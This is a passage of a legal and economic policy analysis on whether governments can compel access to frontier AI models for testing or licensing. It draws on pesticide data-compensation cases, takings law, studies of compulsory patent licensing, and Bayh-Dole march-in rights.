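Congress amended the Act again in 1978 and removed the exemption for health, safety and environmental data. *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* (1985) describes the new terms. For ten years after a company registered a new active ingredient, later applicants needed its permission to rely on its data. For other data submitted since 1970, later applicants could rely on the tests for fifteen years if they offered to pay, and free of charge after that. If the two companies had not agreed on a price, or a way to set one, within ninety days, either could ask a federal mediation service to appoint an arbitrator. The arbitrator's decision was final except in cases of fraud or other misconduct. A data owner who refused to take part lost the payment, and an applicant who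 refused lost the registration. The EPA continued to process the application during the dispute, because the Act did not let disagreements over payment delay approval.

The EPA could also release the safety data to the public, though not to foreign or multinational pesticide companies. It had to keep manufacturing processes secret unless it found that disclosure was needed to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. Officials who leaked data faced criminal penalties.

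Monsanto sued over the data it had submitted, which had cost it more than $23.6 million and which it had guarded closely. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret which state law treats as property is also property under the Takings Clause. A secret is valuable because only its owner has it, so the owner loses that advantage once others may use the information, even if the owner can still use it too.

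Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch of data. There was no taking of data submitted from October 1978 on, because Monsanto knew the rules and chose to submit in return for permission to sell. Nor was there a taking of data submitted before October 1972, because nobody had promised Monsanto secrecy and the industry was already closely regulated. Justice O'Connor declined to join that part of the opinion. Between those dates, the statute had explicitly promised confidentiality. If the EPA broke that promise and arbitration did not cover the loss in the data's market value, the government would owe the difference.

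The EPA argued that federal law had displaced whatever property rights Missouri gave Monsanto. The court replied that this would make the Takings Clause meaningless. It did not object that rivals gained most directly, because Congress could reasonably want to avoid duplicate testing and bring products to market sooner. It also overturned an order that had stopped the EPA from using the data, because Monsanto could claim compensation later and so had no right to block the use beforehand. In practice, this puts a trade secret owner in much the same position as a patent owner under section 1498, provided that some statute authorises what the government is doing.

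A year later thirteen chemical companies challenged the arbitration, arguing that only judges with life tenure could decide what their data were worth. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Congress may let arbitrators divide costs among companies that voluntarily take part in a regulatory programme. Congress had stopped using the EPA to value the data because the agency lacked the expertise and the disputes had stalled the registration process. Large manufacturers and their smaller competitors had negotiated arbitration as the alternative. But the Act gave arbitrators no formula for setting payment. One of the companies, Stauffer, complained that its award was too low, and the court left open whether the standard for payment was too vague to be constitutional. Boyd, in a law review article on health and safety data, argues that rules of this kind have often protected the original submitter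 poorly.

### Pesticide data as a template for AI models

Of all these precedents, the pesticide scheme comes closest to compelling access to a secret. It made companies submit their data as a condition of selling the product, whereas section 1498 has no means of making a company hand over what it keeps secret. Congress could do the same with AI by forbidding companies to sell access to a frontier model unless they had first opened it to government testers. A company would know the terms before it trained the model, so under *Monsanto*'s reasoning its claim for compensation would be weak. Models also age much faster than pesticides. Even if the law exempted every existing model, within a year or two it would cover most of those in use. A ten-year exclusive period would be far too long for a model, and a few months would be closer to the equivalent.

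The later applicant in the pesticide scheme relied on data the EPA held, without needing to see them. Similarly, a tester can study a model through a special interface while the lab keeps the weights. The pesticide scheme therefore supports this kind of access much better than it supports handing over the weights.

The pesticide data, though, were test results showing that a product was safe enough to sell. A rival that relied on them still had to know how to make the chemical, and Congress deliberately kept manufacturing processes out of the disclosure rules. The nearest equivalent in AI is a lab's own safety evaluations. Weights are the product itself, so a legislature that demanded a copy of them would go well beyond what the court approved in 1984.

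Later cases have also narrowed the argument that submission is voluntary. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to disclose each brand's ingredients to the state, which could then publish them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Supreme Court held that the government had taken property when it required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop. The government had cited *Monsanto*, but the court answered that a permit to sell a dangerous pesticide is a government benefit that can carry conditions, whereas people need no such benefit to sell raisins. Frontier AI falls somewhere between the two, because it is hazardous enough that legislatures have begun to regulate it, but a US company needs no general licence to sell it. Compulsory safety testing would probably survive this objection. A rule that every lab must give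 the government a working copy of its model would be much closer to the requirement in *Horne*.

A current lawsuit challenges a far milder demand. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block it, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, sees some strength in one part of the claim, because the law covers models released since 2022, whose developers could not have known about it. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder for xAI to show that compliance gives away anything valuable.

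In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly. xAI took its appeal to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) found no decision ten days later. A lab that objected to surrendering its weights would not have this problem, because it could identify a specific file.

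### What compulsory access would cost

Takings law treats a partial interference more leniently than an outright seizure. MBHB explains that if the government took full title to a patent, the owner could claim its whole market value. If the government only imposed a non-exclusive licence, a court would weigh the economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, including whether it had singled out one company. The owner might then get little or nothing. Much the same would presumably apply to an AI model.

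In this hypothetical example, a lab has spent $2 billion developing a model and expects future profits from it worth $8 billion today. A government agency wants to use the model for a year, for which the lab would charge $120 million. A contractor with its own computers would do the work for $100 million if it had the weights. The work would account for 0.25% of the model's total expected use. If the weights leaked, other companies would run their own copies, and the lab's remaining profits would be worth $2 billion.

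| Measure of compensation | Calculation (hypothetical figures) | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty on use | 10% of the contractor's $100 million | $10 million |
| Share of development cost, in proportion to use | 0.25% of $2.4 billion (cost plus 20% profit) | $6 million |
| Share of development cost, divided equally between two users | Half of $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Loss of market value after a leak | $8 billion less $2 billion | $6 billion |

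The $10 million royalty follows *Leesona*. It is above the $6 million floor, the agency's share of the development cost, and below the $20 million ceiling, the amount the agency saves by using the contractor. *Leesona* was a patent case, and a court dealing with a trade secret might prefer another measure, such as the profit the lab itself would have made by selling the year's use. That profit could not exceed $120 million.

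An equal split makes some sense between pesticide companies, because the second company gets to compete with the first, but it makes very little sense for an agency that only runs tests. The lab could reasonably ask for a payment on that scale if the government let a commercial rival use the weights.

The leak costs 600 times as much as the royalty because it ends the model's exclusivity, while the royalty pays for one more user of a model that is still exclusive. Compensation depends on what the owner lost rather than what the government gained, so an agency that used the weights for one afternoon and then published them could owe the full $6 billion. At these figures, a 1-in-600 chance of a leak has the same expected cost as the entire royalty.

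The lab might never collect that money. If officials deliberately released the weights under a statute, the lab would have a strong takings claim. If hackers stole the weights from a government server, the claim might fail under the distinction in *Demodulation*, because no official would have decided to take anything. The lab would then need a contract in which the government had promised to keep the weights secure and to pay if it failed, so a sensible lab would negotiate harder over that clause than over the royalty.

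The government therefore owes little if the weights stay with the lab. Testers can study the model through an API, or with white-box tools on the lab's premises, without ending its exclusivity. If the government must hold a copy, it can limit the lab's loss by keeping the copy in one secure place for a fixed period, barring the lab's competitors from the work, and forbidding anyone to use the outputs to train a commercial rival. It can publish the test results without revealing how the model works, as Congress did when it separated safety data from manufacturing processes.

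A law that reaches back to finished models is more open to the argument xAI is making than one in force before training begins, because the earlier law gives labs notice. A government should also not promise more secrecy than it means to keep. Monsanto could still claim compensation only for data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality that Congress later withdrew.

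## What forced licensing did to later invention

The usual economic objection to forced licensing is that it discourages labs from developing new models, even if compensation covers their losses on existing ones. A company that expects the state to override its control of a technology expects to earn less from it, and so will spend less on developing the next one. Epstein and Kieff (2011) describe the underlying view that innovation depends on predictable enforcement of the right to exclude others. Drug companies make the same argument. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, quote Merck's complaint that Brazil's licence on efavirenz would "hurt patients who require new life-saving therapies". The argument also recurs in the debate over march-in rights.

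Many economists are less sure. *The Political Economy of Patent Policy Reform in the United States* (Scherer, 2006) cites research which found that patents played a surprisingly minor part in established corporations' decisions to invest in new technology. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a company without competitors may invest too little, because a new product partly replaces profits it already earns from the old one. Letting rivals in could therefore push the owner to invent more. Since theory allows either result, the evidence has to come from cases in which a government opened up someone's patents.

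### What the licensees invented

In October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act. Just before the armistice, it amended the Act to confiscate every enemy-owned patent. German firms dominated synthetic chemistry and had received 70% of the US patents on synthetic organic compounds granted between 1900 and 1910. From 1919 to 1926, the Chemical Foundation licensed the confiscated patents to American companies on the government's behalf and collected the royalties.

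Moser and Voena treated this as a natural experiment, an event that affects some cases and spares similar ones. The US patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses. Of 7,248 chemical subclasses, 336 contained at least one of the 727 licensed patents. Tariffs and better scientific training helped American chemists in all the subclasses, but only those 336 had licences. Moser and Voena compared American inventors' patents in the two groups before and after the Act. Each licensed subclass gained about 0.15 extra patents a year, compared with an average output of 0.62 per subclass, and they put the overall increase at about 20%. French inventors could not take out licences, and their patenting showed no such effect. A narrower test, limited to primary subclasses, found an 8% increase that was not statistically significant, although each additional licence still had a clear effect.

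The gains became statistically clear only in 1927 and were largest for patents that inventors applied for from about 1929, six to nine years after the foundation had granted most of the licences. Winthrop Chemical had acquired Bayer's machinery as well as its patents but could not work out how to make the sixty-three drugs it was supposed to sell, because the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors. Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green. BASF had patented the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia without disclosing the details of the catalyst, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce it. Du Pont's own licences raised its patenting about four times as much as licences held by other companies did. That fits the idea that companies learn mainly by making things, though Du Pont chose which licences to take and may have picked fields where it was already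 making progress.

The other well-studied American case involved a domestic monopoly. In 1949 the US government sued the Bell System, the country's dominant telephone company, for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, which required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of those in force in the United States. Most came from Bell Labs, whose researchers had invented the transistor.

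Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other companies built on Bell's technology by counting their patents' citations to Bell's. Citations rose by 17% in the first five years, or about 1,000 in total. The comparison group was a set of closely matched patents that Bell did not own, according to the published version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020). Citations to the two groups had followed similar trends before the decree, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore credited the lawsuit with allowing an independent semiconductor industry to start.

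Almost none of the increase came in telecommunications, where the government had wanted it. Bell made its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric, and its local telephone companies refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could use Bell's patents for free but had hardly anyone to sell to. But 58% of the patents had their main use in other industries, where Bell did not control the customers. The ban on Bell entering those industries also assured newcomers that it would not compete with them later, so the licences may not explain all of the increase. The breakup of the Bell System in 1984 went further than licensing, and US patenting in telecommunications then rose by 19%, driven by companies unrelated to Bell.

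### What the owners did next

The objection concerns patent owners, so higher patenting by licensees does not answer it. In *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015) studied how the wartime licences affected German inventors. They collected 79,591 chemical patents issued in Germany on applications from 1900 to 1930 and sorted them into 212 fields, 101 of which included at least one patent licensed in the United States. After the licensing, German inventors applied for about three more patents a year in each of those 101 fields, relative to the other fields, an increase of 28% on the earlier average of 10.8. They should have moved away from those fields if losing control of their patents discouraged invention.

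Some of that was probably defensive patenting of little value. German patent owners paid annual fees that rose steeply, so they tended to drop patents they didn't think were worth keeping. When Baten and colleagues counted only patents renewed for at least five years, the increase was 17%. Firms whose own patents had been licensed also patented more in the affected fields, by an estimated 91% over the whole period. A more cautious estimate is 35%, using data only up to 1924, before the largest of these firms combined as IG Farben.

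Baten and colleagues attribute the increase to competition. Both American and German companies had entered the licensed fields, and newcomers accounted for 39% of German firms' patents there after 1918. The increase also came mainly from fields that a few firms had previously dominated. There was at least one large exception, azo dyes, which had the most licensed patents of any field (436). German patenting in azo dyes fell from about 29 patents a year to 24. Baten and colleagues point out that the dye makers had too much capacity once wartime demand collapsed.

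They also warn that German firms saw the confiscation as a one-off event caused by a war. Firms that expect more confiscations may cut their research, so the authors recommend forced licensing only where a government can credibly promise to reserve it for exceptional emergencies.

Drug companies have had more reason to expect compulsory licensing to be repeated. A 2003 study by Colleen Chien compared drug companies' inventive activity before and after six compulsory licences and found no uniform decline. Six comparisons are weak evidence, and *The Impact of Weakened Patent Rights on Innovation* (Baik, Lemus and Marshall, 2025) cites other work that reached the opposite conclusion. It also finds that the threat of compulsory licensing was enough to cause serious harm. In July 1997 South Africa passed a law that would let it obtain patented HIV drugs cheaply, and Brazil and other countries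 followed with their own threats or licences.

No other disease is quite like HIV, so the researchers built a comparison by combining several diseases. They weighted breast cancer at 57% and a general cancer category at 25%, so that the number of drugs in development closely matched the number for HIV from 1991 to mid-1997. From then until the end of 2006, HIV had on average 138 fewer drugs in development than this comparison, a shortfall equal to 47% of its July 1997 level. For drugs in the later stages of clinical trials, the shortfall was 42, or 61%. When they ran the same test on the other 88 diseases, they found that a gap as large as the main one would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

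The 47% figure implies that about 290 HIV drugs were in development in July 1997 and 232 at the end of the period, by which time the comparison group had grown to 446. Most of the final gap therefore comes from growth in research on other diseases, chiefly cancer, rather than from a fall in HIV research. Without the general cancer category, the effect is negligible until the early 2000s, as Baik and colleagues acknowledge, although the result for later-stage drugs holds up better.

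Better treatment is another possible explanation for the decline. Highly effective drug combinations arrived in the mid-1990s and made HIV manageable, which left less to gain from a new drug. Baik and colleagues argue that this would have slowed research gradually, whereas the decline was abrupt. But the 47% is an average over more than nine years, and the gap they estimate widens throughout, which weakens their argument. A lasting threat probably did discourage some HIV research, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

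### From published patents to secret weights

An order that opened a frontier lab's patents would resemble the German and Bell cases fairly closely. It would probably do little damage to investment, since patents are not these labs' main protection. It might also do little good, because American chemical companies needed most of a decade to make full use of their licences, and a frontier model can be out of date within months. Rivals would also face a problem similar to the one Bell's competitors had, because free use of a patented method does not supply the computers, data or customers they need to compete.

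Under forced licensing of weights, a rival with enough computers could run the model at once, without the years of failed batches that gave German firms time to respond. The economics look more like those of drugs than of dyes. Baik and colleagues cite an estimate of about $2.5 billion for developing a new drug, which a generic manufacturer can then copy cheaply. A lab likewise pays for research and training before it has anything to sell, while a rival that received the weights would pay only to run them. The HIV study is therefore the closer comparison, though its evidence is weaker.

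The competitive response that Baten and colleagues found may not occur in frontier AI either. It was strongest where a few firms had dominated. They cite a theory that explains this by arguing that a new rival spurs the incumbent to invent when an industry has little competition, but mostly reduces what the winner can earn when firms are already closely matched. Frontier AI looks concentrated because only a handful of companies build the models, but those companies compete closely and replace their models often. Licensing one lab's weights to the others could leave each lab hoping that another would pay for the next model.

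The wartime licences also let American companies use foreign companies' patents, so any loss of research would have fallen mainly on Germany. A US power to force US labs to license their models would put the country's own research at risk. A smaller country that forced an American lab to license a model would risk less of its own research, but the lab might stop offering its models there.

Labs could anticipate a permanent power, whereas German firms could not withdraw patents they had already published. A lab that expected an order for its weights could keep its best model for internal use, write less down, or train and store its models in another country. Moving would be expensive, since a lab needs many chips, a lot of electricity and staff willing to go, but secrecy would cost much less. The studies described here would not have reliably detected greater secrecy, because they count patents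 and drugs in development, and a company can do more research while publishing less of it. More secrecy would be a particular problem for safety researchers, who need to know that a model exists and roughly what it can do.

### Licensing rivals or testing the model

Most of these worries are about giving a model to rivals, which a government does not need to do in order to test it. In a hypothetical case, a lab can spend $10 billion developing a model and expects to earn $12 billion from it, after running costs, in a single year on the market. If the government licenses the weights to competitors, the lab will earn only $3 billion, including royalties. If the probability of such a licence is *p*, the lab's expected earnings are 12 − 9*p* billion dollars, so the project is worth starting only if *p* is below about 22%. If the same model cost $4 billion to develop, the lab would go ahead at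 any probability up to 89%. Large fixed costs therefore make investment much more sensitive to the threat of licensing. A modest royalty would not remove the problem, but full compensation would, because the lab would earn $12 billion either way.

Suppose instead that the government requires tests that cost the lab $50 million in staff time and computing. Even if the tests are certain to happen, the lab still expects to earn $11.95 billion, so it builds the model.

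Delay could cost far more than the tests. If newer models will make this one obsolete on the same date no matter when it is released, each month of delay costs the lab about $1 billion, and a two-month delay uses up its entire profit. Testers could avoid most of that cost by running their tests alongside the lab's own pre-release checks, or by accepting a fixed deadline.

None of the studies measured what happens when a government may only inspect a technology, so the small effect in this example is calculated rather than observed. It also depends on labs believing that the government will stop at testing. Once officials hold a copy of the weights, a later administration might share it with a favoured contractor, and labs would have to allow for that when planning the next year's spending. Testing on the lab's own premises makes it easier to believe that the government will go no further,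 because it never has a copy to share.

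## March-in rights and other rights that follow federal funding

A government has a better claim to override a private owner when taxpayers paid for the invention. The Government Accountability Office's *Intellectual Property* (2026) reports that US agencies committed about $102 billion to basic and applied research in fiscal year 2023, including about $42 billion to universities and about $17 billion to businesses. Several rights come with that money, and march-in rights are the best known. No agency has ever used them, and they would do little to open a frontier model. An agency can get much more access by writing it into a contract before it pays.

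### The Bayh-Dole bargain

Until 1980 the government generally kept title to inventions it had paid for, and companies turned few of them into products. The Bayh-Dole Act let universities, small businesses and other recipients own the patents, to give them a reason to develop or license the inventions. However, a 2018 article cited in *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) argues that exclusive university licences stop other scientists from using basic biomedical knowledge.

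In exchange for ownership, the government has three rights over a subject invention.

| Right | When it applies | Who may use the invention | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government licence | Whenever a funding recipient keeps title | The government and its contractors, for government purposes | Nothing further |
| March-in | After the funding agency finds one of four legal grounds | Whoever receives the licence, including a commercial rival | Reasonable terms, which may include a royalty |
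| Loss of title | After the recipient misses a reporting or filing deadline | The government, as owner, and anyone it licenses | Nothing |

The government licence is the easiest to use. An agency does not have to prove that the owner did anything wrong, and it owes no royalty, whereas under section 1498 it would have to pay afterwards. But it cannot use this licence to let a company sell a competing product to the public, which is what march-in rights are for.

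According to GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026), a federal agency can take title to an invention it funded if the university misses any of three deadlines. The university must disclose the invention to the agency within two months of hearing about it from the inventor, decide within two years of that disclosure whether to keep title, and usually apply for a patent within a year of deciding. Recipients of federal funding reported about 50,000 inventions to 30 agencies from 2020 to 2024. They kept title to 56% and declined it for 21%, mostly because they saw little commercial potential, and had yet to decide on most of the rest.

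### Section 203 step by step

March-in rights come from section 203 of title 35 of the US Code. Before using them, an agency must establish that the invention is a subject invention, which may not be clear from the patent. Owners are supposed to disclose federal support in their patents, but GAO found that some leave it out or name the wrong grant. It also found that some patents disclose federal support but cover no subject invention. An agency may therefore have to check an inventor's publications and past work against its own grant records.

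Only the agency that funded the invention can march in. The U.S. Code's *March-in rights* covers inventions owned by small businesses and nonprofits, but section 210 extends the power to funding agreements with larger companies. A frontier lab's size would therefore not exempt it. The agency can also act against a company that later bought the patent or holds an exclusive licence on it.

The agency must then find that at least one of four grounds makes action necessary:

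- The owner has not taken effective steps towards "practical application" of the invention and is not expected to do so within a reasonable time.
- The owner and its licensees are not reasonably satisfying a health or safety need.
- They are not meeting requirements for public use that federal regulations specify.
- An exclusive licensee has broken its agreement to manufacture substantially in the United States, or the owner never obtained such an agreement or a waiver.

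Before opening a formal proceeding, the agency must notify the owner and offer an informal consultation, which the owner has 30 days to accept. The agency has 120 days after the consultation to decide whether to continue, up from 60 before the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the regulations, revised them. NIST (2023) said it wanted agencies to use the consultation to consider alternatives to marching in.

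An agency that continues with a march-in case must send the owner written notice of its grounds. It can take evidence and hear testimony in a proceeding closed to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024). If it decides to march in, it tells the owner to license a "responsible applicant" on reasonable terms. If the owner refuses, the agency grants the licence itself.

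The owner has 60 days to appeal a march-in decision to the Court of Federal Claims, which reviews the record the agency compiled, according to PolicyRisk. Under the statute, as reproduced in FindLaw's *March-in rights*, a decision based on practical application or public use takes effect only after all appeals are over. The statute does not delay decisions based on health and safety or US manufacturing in this way.

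### The Xtandi petitions

Anyone may ask an agency to march in. Agencies have received about a dozen petitions, most about the price of drugs and other medical products, and have declined every one.

Xtandi is a prostate cancer drug that could cost an uninsured patient as much as $178,000 a year. Research at the University of California, funded by grants from the health and defence departments, led to three patents on it. Between 2016 and 2021, petitioners asked both departments to march in. One person GAO interviewed put the US price at about $190,000 in 2022, compared with $30,000 to $57,000 in other high-income countries.

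The petitioners relied on the Act's definition of practical application, which requires that an invention's benefits be "available to the public on reasonable terms". They argued that Xtandi's price was not a reasonable term. Opponents of this reading say that Congress wanted to get inventions onto the market, not to control prices, and that a drug patients can buy therefore meets the definition.

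Both departments refused. In March 2023, the health department responded to a 2021 petition by saying that Xtandi was widely available and that marching in would not be an effective way to lower the price, given the length of the proceedings and the time left on the patents. The objection about delay is harder to answer than the legal one. Because the petitioners' main ground was practical application, any licence would have had to wait for all the appeals, and the owner could have kept litigating until the patents expired.

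Several people told GAO that march-in is still valuable as leverage. That is possible, but Brazil's threats lowered drug prices because companies took them seriously, and companies have less reason to believe a US agency's threat after more than four decades of refusals. Universities also have a simpler remedy for neglected inventions, the problem march-in was designed to address. Their licences usually set development deadlines, and they can end the licence of a company that misses them.

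### The unfinished guidance on price

Successive administrations have taken opposite positions on whether price can justify march-in. In January 2021, at the end of Donald Trump's first term, NIST proposed to bar agencies from marching in solely because of a product's price. NIST left this clause out of the final rule after receiving 81,253 submissions and an order from President Biden to consider dropping it. Its draft guidance of December 2023 let agencies consider price under both the practical-application and the health-and-safety grounds.

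NIST's draft was more cautious than the reaction to it suggests. It would not have bound any agency, and it did not define an unreasonable price. Three of its eight hypothetical cases were about drugs, but none of those discussed price. The only two that did were about water purification and respiratory masks in a public health emergency.

NIST received 51,762 comments that took a side, from 29,202 people and organisations, and about 91% of the comments supported the draft. All 52 comments from universities opposed it, most on the grounds that companies would be less willing to license university inventions if an agency might later object to the price. The comments are not a representative poll, since many people sent more than one.

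Both camps may have overestimated how many drugs were at stake. GAO describes a study of 883 drugs approved from 1985 to 2022, which found that only 18 were covered solely by patents disclosing federal funding. If a drug also has other patents, those could still block a generic manufacturer after an agency licensed the federally funded ones.

In February 2026, GAO reported that NIST had no timeline for finishing its draft guidance on march-in rights. Officials said there was too little agreement among agencies and outside groups, and that NIST had to reconsider its next steps after the administration changed in January 2025. According to Zhang, the new administration had not rescinded the draft as of October 2025.

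### Commerce and Harvard

On 8 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard's president, Alan Garber, that his department was beginning the march-in process. As MBHB explains, Lutnick invoked both section 203, to license Harvard's patents to others, and section 202, to take title to inventions that Harvard had reported late. He also accused the university of neglecting the preference for US manufacturing and of failing to put inventions to practical use.

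Harvard had until 5 September to list every patent that came from federal grants, with disclosure dates, current uses and full licensing terms. Patel and Yoon noted in *Trump Administration To Investigate Harvard’s Patents* that Lutnick did not identify any patent for which Harvard might have broken the rules.

There is a reasonable case for such an audit. The law requires universities to report inventions, and agencies told GAO that some reports are incomplete. During Trump's first term, regulators removed the time limit for the government to reclaim title, so a university can still lose its patent over an old mistake. A senior administration official defended the review, saying the Act ensures that Americans benefit from inventions their taxes funded, according to The Standard's *Harvard patents targeted by Trump administration*.

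The letter's timing and content point more towards political leverage. The administration had suspended more than $2 billion of Harvard's research funding in a dispute over alleged antisemitism, and the two sides were discussing a settlement. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Weathers a Year of Turmoil* (2026) describes the government as using "every lever at its disposal" after the university rejected its demands for federal oversight. Lutnick also declared Harvard in breach while requesting the records needed to determine whether a breach had occurred. The law firm Tarter Krinsky & Drogin's note *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?* calls this paradoxical and adds that he did not follow the required procedure.

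Commerce was probably the wrong department for most of the patents, because Harvard gets most of its federal research money from other agencies, chiefly the National Institutes of Health. Lisa Ouellette, a Stanford law professor, told Higher Ed Dive that she saw no legal theory behind the move. She also doubted it was an effective punishment, since many universities make no money from their patents. Justin Mendoza, whose organisation supports marching in to make drugs affordable, thought this use looked like an abuse of the Act.

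Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited* found no sign that any funding agency had begun a proceeding. Tarter Krinsky & Drogin later wrote that there had been no public news about the demand since the letter, and GAO's February 2026 report still described march-in rights as never exercised. On that evidence, the threat is dormant, but Commerce has not formally dropped it.

### March-in on a frontier lab's training method

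Suppose a frontier lab owns a patent on a training method that halves the cost of building a model, and the Department of Energy wants other companies to be able to use it.

The department would probably fail at the first step, because frontier labs pay for most of their research with private investment and revenue. A separate federal project on a related topic generally does not turn a privately funded method into a subject invention. The method would be a subject invention, however, if the lab had the idea privately but first got it to work under an Energy Department contract, so a careful lab would complete a successful training run with the method before signing one.

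The method must also be patentable, and many advances in training are not. If federal money paid for a patentable method, the lab must report it to the agency in enough technical detail to explain how it works, even if the lab would rather keep it secret. This reporting duty is the closest the Bayh-Dole Act comes to requiring delivery of the technology, but the agency receives a written description rather than a working model.

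Even with a federally funded patent, the department would struggle to find a ground:

- **Practical application.** The lab uses the method every day and sells access to the resulting model, so the department would have to argue, as the Xtandi petitioners did, that the terms are unreasonable. It would have a better case if the lab used the method only for a model it kept to itself, because the public would then get little benefit from the invention.
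- **Health or safety.** The department would need to show that other companies' lack of this method leaves a need unmet. That might work for a patented technique that detects dangerous behaviour in models, but a cheaper way to train them is a poor candidate.
- **Public use.** Some federal regulation would first have to set requirements for using the invention. A patent on monitoring that regulators required every lab to install could meet this test.
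- **US manufacturing.** The rule concerns products made under exclusive licences. It is unclear whether training a model counts as manufacturing, and a lab that trains its models in the United States would comply anyway.

The informal stage alone could take five months or more. After a formal proceeding and appeals, the method might well be obsolete.

If the department won on every point, its licensee could use the method but would get none of the lab's code, data or weights, because a patent licence doesn't include them. The licensee might also need the lab's other patents, which federal money did not pay for. Health department researchers found the same problem with drugs. Of 63 products with at least one unexpired patent disclosing federal funding, 50 also had other patents.

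A safety researcher would gain even less, because permission to train a different model would not help them examine the lab's model.

### Where federal money reaches AI

University patents are the most likely place to find a subject invention in AI. Federal agencies fund more than half of the research at US academic institutions. Of the 129,643 patents that disclosed federal support and had application dates from 2000 to 2024, GAO classed 13,720, or roughly one in ten, as involving computer technology. Most computer technology is not AI, and a patent count is weak evidence of how many of these inventions companies use.

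A licence to a federally funded patent may give a competitor little of what it needs, as Google's history shows. Stanford owned the patent on PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, and licensed it exclusively to Google. The patent acknowledged support from the National Science Foundation. An agency with valid grounds could have ordered a licence for a rival search engine, but the rival would still have had to build its own index of the web and buy its own computers.

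Small-business research awards are another source of government rights. Small companies declined title to only 8% of the inventions they reported from 2020 to 2024, the lowest rate of any major group. If a frontier lab buys the patent on one of these inventions, the government keeps its rights in that patent, but the award does not give the agency a claim on everything else the lab owns.

Partnerships with national laboratories often fall outside the Bayh-Dole Act. Under a common form of agreement, the laboratory contributes staff and equipment but no money. The company can keep its existing trade secrets confidential. It normally owns what its employees invent, and the government receives a free licence to use those inventions for its own purposes. A partnership can still give a laboratory access to a model if the company agrees, as OpenAI did in January 2025 when it agreed to deploy one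 of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

The largest direct payments to frontier labs may also fall outside march-in rights. In mid-2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's was an "other transaction", and the Bayh-Dole Act applies only to ordinary contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. In an other transaction, the two sides negotiate who gets which rights, so an agency could ask for more than the Act would give it or settle for less.

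### Access terms agreed in advance

A contract can require delivery, which march-in rights cannot. US procurement rules separate what a contractor must hand over from what the government may then do with it. The contract lists the items for delivery, and "data rights" clauses govern their use. For software that is not sold commercially, the Defense Department's standard clauses depend on who paid for its development:

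- If the government paid for everything, it gets unlimited rights and may share or publish the software.
- If both sides paid, it may share the software with other contractors for government work but not for commercial use. After five years, unless the parties agree otherwise, its rights become unlimited.
- If the company paid for everything, the government gets restricted rights, which mostly confine the software to its own use.

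When the government buys commercial software, however, it normally accepts the same licence as other customers. API access to a frontier model is a commercial product that the lab developed with its own money. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. Those offers gave officials accounts but not the model weights, which stayed with the companies.

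An agency has a somewhat stronger position if it pays a lab to retrain a model for its own work. A standard clause in defence contracts lets the department order software generated under the contract for up to three years after the work ends, even if it was not an original deliverable. But officials wrote these rules for programs and documents, and it is unclear how model weights fit the definitions. Most of the retrained model would also be work the lab had already paid for. Labs can sometimes store the changes in a small separate file called an adapter, but an agency with full rights to the adapter would still need the original model to run it.

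An agency that wants the weights should therefore name them in the contract, along with the software needed to run them, and specify where it will keep them and who may use them. The general rules may also change. COGR, an association of research institutions, lists an overhaul of the federal procurement rules on patents, data and copyrights among the developments of 2025.

The government can also attach access terms to the computing power it provides. The Department of Energy generally lets scientists use its research facilities, including supercomputers, for free if they intend to publish their results, and charges the full cost to users who keep their results private. It could similarly offer AI companies cheaper computing if they open the resulting models to government testers and approved outside researchers.

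In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres, with similar conditions on security and model evaluation. President Trump revoked the order that July.

His administration has since shown more interest in revenue than in access. Lutnick has said that the government should receive half the profit from university patents that federal research produces. In a funding solicitation that Physics Today dates to 24 September 2025, NIST warned that award winners might have to pay royalties or share revenue "to ensure a return on investment to the government". Physics Today observed that taking a cut from university patents would seemingly violate the Bayh-Dole Act. Zhang quotes an estimate by Stephen Ezell, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, that the government already collects 20 times more in tax from university research parks than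 half of university royalties would bring in. Allen (2026) rejects the wider idea of managing federal research like a venture fund in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*.

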